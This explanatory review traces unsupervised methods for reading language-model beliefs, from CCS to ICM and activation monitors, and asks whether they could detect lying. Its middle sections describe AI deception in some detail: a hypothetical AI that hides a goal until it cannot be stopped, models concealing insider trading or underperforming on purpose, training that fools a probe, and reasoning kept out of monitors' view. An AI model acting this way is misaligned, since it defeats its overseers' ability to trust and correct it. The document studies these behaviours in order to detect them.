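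In the original paper, CCS had already had trouble with GPT-J, another next-word model. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang studied the causes and improved CCS's performance on next-word models, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Alex Mallen. They also used joined statements to make CCS fully unsupervised, a step Burns and colleagues had proposed but not tried. CCS did well with some other next-word models, including Chinchilla on film reviews and Llama-2-7b on product reviews. Both experiments used activations from well before the last layer, which fits Roger's finding that the last layer of GPT-J is a poor place to look.

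### Repairs and retests

Burns had anticipated part of this criticism in his companion post to the paper, where he wrote that even if a future model represents its beliefs, CCS might find a different truth-like feature. He hoped that there would be only a few candidates and that researchers could pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Chan had criticized the paper's scoring but still credited the paper with opening up this line of research.

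Schouten and Bloem describe a fix by Walter Laurito and colleagues that sorts the activations into clusters and then normalizes each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference that misled the probes. The method improved the accuracy of CCS in various settings, but it can help only with features that produce recognizable clusters.

The most informative repair, Schouten and Bloem's own, looks for directions where the variation cancels out when the two halves of each pair are added together, relative to how much variation there was before. The CCS loss instead favors whatever varies most. The new method is an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly, without random starts. On the datasets where CCS gives stable results, it matches CCS to within a point or two. It also returns a ranked list of directions, so a researcher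 can see when a dataset contains more than one strong candidate.

COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, was such a dataset. CCS typically scored 55%, and the best of 30 runs reached 68%. The top direction on the new list tracked whether an answer describes something pleasant. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, which supports Burns's hope that truth may be on a short list. But Schouten and Bloem identified this second direction by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have for the questions Burns cares about most.

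Burns later worked at Anthropic on a different unsupervised method, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that avoids simple contradictions and lets the model predict each label from all the others. It then trains the model on those labels, without using a probe. On math solutions and TruthfulQA, this worked as well as training on the correct answers. The method reached 80% accuracy at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for human judges.

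The method still depends on which concepts are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a task in which the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than chance. They designed the task to be impossible, since no model could guess such a preference. But a model's concept of truth might also be less prominent than another concept that fits the data.

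Canavan and colleagues tested for that in 2026, using Llama 3.1 models. They gave the models a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, along with a character who agreed with one of the two at random. In other versions, they added punctuation to one solution or changed its tense. They also used political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, and worded the prompt to ask for one or the other. Most methods found political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy.

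Principal component analysis, methods that rely on prompts alone, and a probe trained with labels on easy number comparisons also failed to perform reliably in these tests, so the failures were not specific to CCS. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled examples, sometimes helped but did not solve the problem.

A probe that starts out accurate may not stay accurate. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that 70 of 100 trained CCS probes reached at least 90% accuracy on general factual questions when no conversation came first. After longer conversations, those same probes often did worse than chance on the same kind of question. The probes' loss cannot reveal this reversal.

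## From reading a model's beliefs to making it honest

Burns told Trazzi that honesty is "mostly sufficient for alignment", though he said this depends on exactly what one means by alignment, honesty and lying. He explained that "every story of alignment that is actually scary to me" involves AI systems deceiving people in some way. If a model were always honest, its developers could ask it whether it was going to do something dangerous on purpose, and stop it if it said yes.

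Asking a model about deliberate harm misses some dangers, because an honest model can still cause harm by mistake or help a user who wants to do harm. It could also truthfully deny having a dangerous plan today and form one next week, although developers could keep asking. Burns's claim is strongest for a capable system that works against its developers while pretending to cooperate, because it could not keep up the pretense if it answered questions honestly.

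### Whether a lie leaves a trace

The plan requires a way to tell whether a model is being honest. Burns expects a lying model to be aware, in some sense, that it is lying, so something in its activations would correlate with its lies. In the simplest case, a single neuron might track whether the model is in "deceptive mode". If the signal is more complicated, a small neural network trained on the activations might detect it.

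One reader of the interview objected that people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI might do the same. An AI with a hidden goal could modify itself so that it sincerely does what its operators want. One small part of its network, which the rest cannot access, would keep checking whether the AI had become too powerful to stop. Once it had, the AI would drop its cooperative goal and pursue the hidden one. A lie detector would not reveal the hidden goal before then, because the AI would not be lying.

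The reader also doubted that lie detection could work for long. A system can deliberately deceive its operators only if it can reason about what they believe, and a system that can do that might also be clever enough to invent this kind of self-deception.

The second argument is weaker than the first. Rewriting its own network that precisely seems much harder for a model than lying, so models might be able to lie long before they could hide it this way. The hidden part would also still be in the activations, where a probe could in principle find it, but researchers would have to look for a dormant goal rather than for lying. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for simply asking the model than for reading its activations.

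Existing experiments mostly concern simpler lies. In early 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using texts in which the model was told to be honest or dishonest. They tested it on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive reply higher than a random honest one, ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, where guessing would give 0.5. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

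Even so, the researchers did not consider the probe a robust defense. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for every lie it caught.

Later that year, another team released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. The detectors they tested consistently missed certain kinds of lies, especially those a reader could not identify from the conversation alone. Reading activations would be most valuable in these cases.

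*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the same collection to study probes trained on one type of lie and tested on others. In its training data, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise gets right. Researchers can apply that definition only when they know the right answer, so they cannot use it to confirm that a probe works on questions whose answers no one knows.

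### The plan for GPT-n

Burns did not expect CCS as it stood to find what GPT-n believes, but in his companion post to the paper he sketched how a better version might. He supposed that GPT-n would represent whether a statement is true even when no person knows, and that few other features would behave like truth. A search could then list all the features that do, and further tests without labels could pick out the model's own belief.

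One worry was that GPT-n might represent a great deal that it doesn't connect to language, like MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games better than people but whose concepts aren't tied to sentences. Burns argued that GPT-n would be different. He imagined a prompt containing many questions too hard for any person, each with its correct answer. A good enough text predictor should continue the pattern by answering the next question correctly. Keeping track of whether the text is true would help it do this, just as keeping track of whether a review is positive helps a model predict the rest of the review.

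Nobody could write that prompt without already knowing the answers. Burns suggested instead prompting GPT-n so that it assigns some probability to the text having been written by a truthful, superhuman speaker. He thought it would be much easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to answer truthfully.

Christiano accepted that GPT-n would continue the pattern, but he did not think this meant a probe could easily read the truth from its activations. For him, that depended on whether "report the truth" is a simpler rule than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss". If it isn't, training may favor a probe that uses the model's knowledge to score well without reporting it honestly. He thought truth was more likely than not to be the simpler rule, at least for some time after models surpass people. Burns was 75% to 80% confident in his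 own version of the hypothesis, mostly because he thought developers could adjust the prompt or the training to make it true. He guessed that Christiano might be at about 60%, so their disagreement may have been small.

### How many candidates there might be

Burns expected the list of truth-like features to be short because most candidates would be of little use to the model. The model might often benefit from representing what people in general would say about a statement, but rarely from representing what Bill Gates would say, unless the prompt asked for it. Burns imagined needing one to three yes-or-no answers to pick the right candidate, and he didn't think needing ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be very different.

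One commenter thought there could be vastly more. Suppose a model stores each of three facts in its own place in the activations:

fact 1 = (1, 0, 0)

fact 2 = (0, 1, 0)

fact 3 = (0, 0, 1)

The negation of each fact has a −1 in place of the 1. Any direction made up of 1s and −1s gives a fact and its negation opposite scores, so it is perfectly consistent by the standard of CCS. But it can still get facts wrong. For example, (1, −1, 1) gives facts 1 and 3 a score of 1 and fact 2 a score of −1, which is wrong for fact 2. There are eight such directions for three facts, and 2^d for d facts. Choosing among them takes d yes-or-no answers, one for each fact, which is as much work as labeling every fact by hand.

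The commenter did not think real models store facts this way, but suggested that they might store groups of facts, such as things that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, and that these groups could combine in a similarly large number of ways. Another commenter replied that a network has too few parameters to hold exponentially many features, so the number of features grows only a little faster than the square of the length of the activation list.

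The two were counting different things. The limit applies to features the network itself computes, while CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, whether or not the network uses it. Burns's short list therefore requires a way to tell the network's own features from other low-loss directions, and CCS doesn't provide one.

### Picking out the model's own belief

Suppose the search has found just two candidate features, "what a human would say" and "what GPT-n believes". Burns proposed telling them apart with questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The human feature should give probabilities near 50%, while the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100%.

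A commenter pointed out that people are sometimes confident and wrong, for example when someone has deceived them. Burns replied that researchers can choose which questions to use and stick to ones people have no real opinion about. The commenter agreed that this might work.

An experiment in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical difficulty. The researchers applied several methods to Llama 3.1 70B, using a mix of solutions to math problems and political value judgments, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the politics. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But the math problems never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in scores, and equal confidence on both kinds of question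 would give about 50%. One method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Value judgments differ from factual questions that nobody can answer, and the researchers call this mixture unrealistic. Still, Burns's test only works if ignorance appears as a probability near 50%, and these methods often gave confident scores where they should not have.

GPT-n might also represent "what a misaligned AI would say". A simulated liar could be just as knowledgeable and confident as an honest simulation, so Burns needed another test. He imagined having both simulations without knowing which was which. The liar says something false exactly when the two disagree, so the researchers know which questions it lies about. They could train one probe to predict the disagreements from the first simulation's activations and another to predict them from the second's. Burns reasoned that lying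 takes deliberate effort, so the liar's activations should predict its lies better than the honest simulation's do.

This test relies on the same premise as the interview, that a liar keeps track of its lies. Burns hoped researchers could force the simulation to do so but did not say how. He also assumed that the simulated liar would not know about the test and adapt to it.

Another commenter suggested checking which candidate follows the rules of logic more closely. A candidate that marks both P and "P implies Q" as true should also mark Q as true. Keeping a false story consistent is harder than describing the world as it is, so the model's own beliefs might pass more of these checks.

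### Training against the detector

Finding a model's beliefs does not by itself make the model honest. The obvious next step is to reward the model when its answers match the probe's output. One commenter objected that a method built on incidental properties of neural networks would probably stop working under this kind of training. Training also changes the activations, and it can produce a match by changing them so that the probe's output is wrong, in which case the model would appear honest without being so.

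Burns agreed that his proposal was not robust enough to train against. He argued that it would still be useful, because developers who only consulted the probe could question a superintelligent model and trust its answers. He also had ideas for making the proposal robust, but thought the simpler problem was worth solving first. With a probe they can only consult, developers could catch a lie but not train the model out of lying, which falls well short of making it honest.

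### What became of unsupervised methods

At OpenAI, Burns led the 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, in which strong models often ended up more accurate than the weaker models that had labeled their training data. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. That result required an extra term in the training loss that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident even when it disagreed with the labels, an idea related to the confidence loss in CCS. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

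Burns returned to unsupervised methods at Anthropic as a co-author of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Wen and colleagues start with a set of unlabeled claims and search for the true-or-false labels that the model finds most coherent. They score a set of labels D as follows:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

To calculate P(D), they hide each label in turn, ask the model to predict it from all the others, and add up the log probabilities it gives the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem that are both labeled "true". The constant α, usually 50 at the start, sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

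There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the existing labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape from poor early choices.

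Suppose the search has wrongly labeled "5 + 5 = 8" as true and correctly labeled "3 + 4 = 7" as true. It then reaches "5 + 5 = 10". The two claims about 5 + 5 cannot both be true, so the search compares keeping 8 as the right answer with switching to 10. Switching fits better with the label on "3 + 4 = 7", so the search corrects its earlier mistake. When the search is finished, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

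Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS on three tasks, using CCS's best layer and its better direction. They also trained models on external labels. These were the correct answers, except on the task of choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, where each label came from one human annotator.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
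| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM has an advantage here because it trains the model itself further, while CCS trains only a small probe. The reply task defines the correct answer as the majority view of four people, so the result means that ICM predicted the group's opinion better than training on individual opinions did.

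The logical checks again mattered less than one might expect. Removing them lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, though they were essential on the reply task, where the search otherwise nearly always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the success to how well the labels predict one another.

That ability comes from the model's outputs, which Burns deliberately avoided using in CCS. Labels for "what most people believe" could also be highly coherent. The gender task shows that outputs can beat human judges, but the model's training text probably contained many examples with the answer, because bloggers often mention who they are. There would be no such examples for a question that nobody has answered.

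The researchers also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labeled 5,000 pairs of replies, and a reward model trained on those labels scored the assistant's replies during further training. They trained a second assistant with a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's own human labels. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the two assistants equally on average. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on math and coding.

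In the original 2025 version of their work, Wen and colleagues reported that an ICM assistant based on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of direct comparisons. In the later version, they found that with 5,000 examples, ICM reward models slightly beat human-supervised ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. Burns's argument implies the opposite trend as models improve. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to win once models are broadly superhuman, because human labels will then be the weaker source.

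In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which the model labels some examples and then uses those labels as a guide for the next round. They found that the most prominent competing features lowered accuracy the most. In the math tests, a character's endorsement of one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points, extra punctuation by less than five, and a change of tense by less than two. The ICM-like method did better than the others at finding sexually explicit comments among toxic ones, but like most of them it failed the test on political statements.

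Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones, a task closer to catching an AI system that misbehaves. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons reached 0.87 on the larger of two Llama models, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods when they had no answers to check them against.

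### Reading activations in practice

AI developers now have a more immediate reason to read activations than the prospect of GPT-n. They often monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

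CCS tried to read a model's beliefs about yes-or-no questions, and one of Anthropic's newer tools does something similar for open-ended thoughts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, without labels. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

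The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not accurate descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Anthropic's interpretability team also helps investigate past incidents, including cyber exploits by AI models against real systems, where it often matters what a model was thinking when it acted. Lindsey writes that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that catch misbehavior as it happens by inspecting activations directly.
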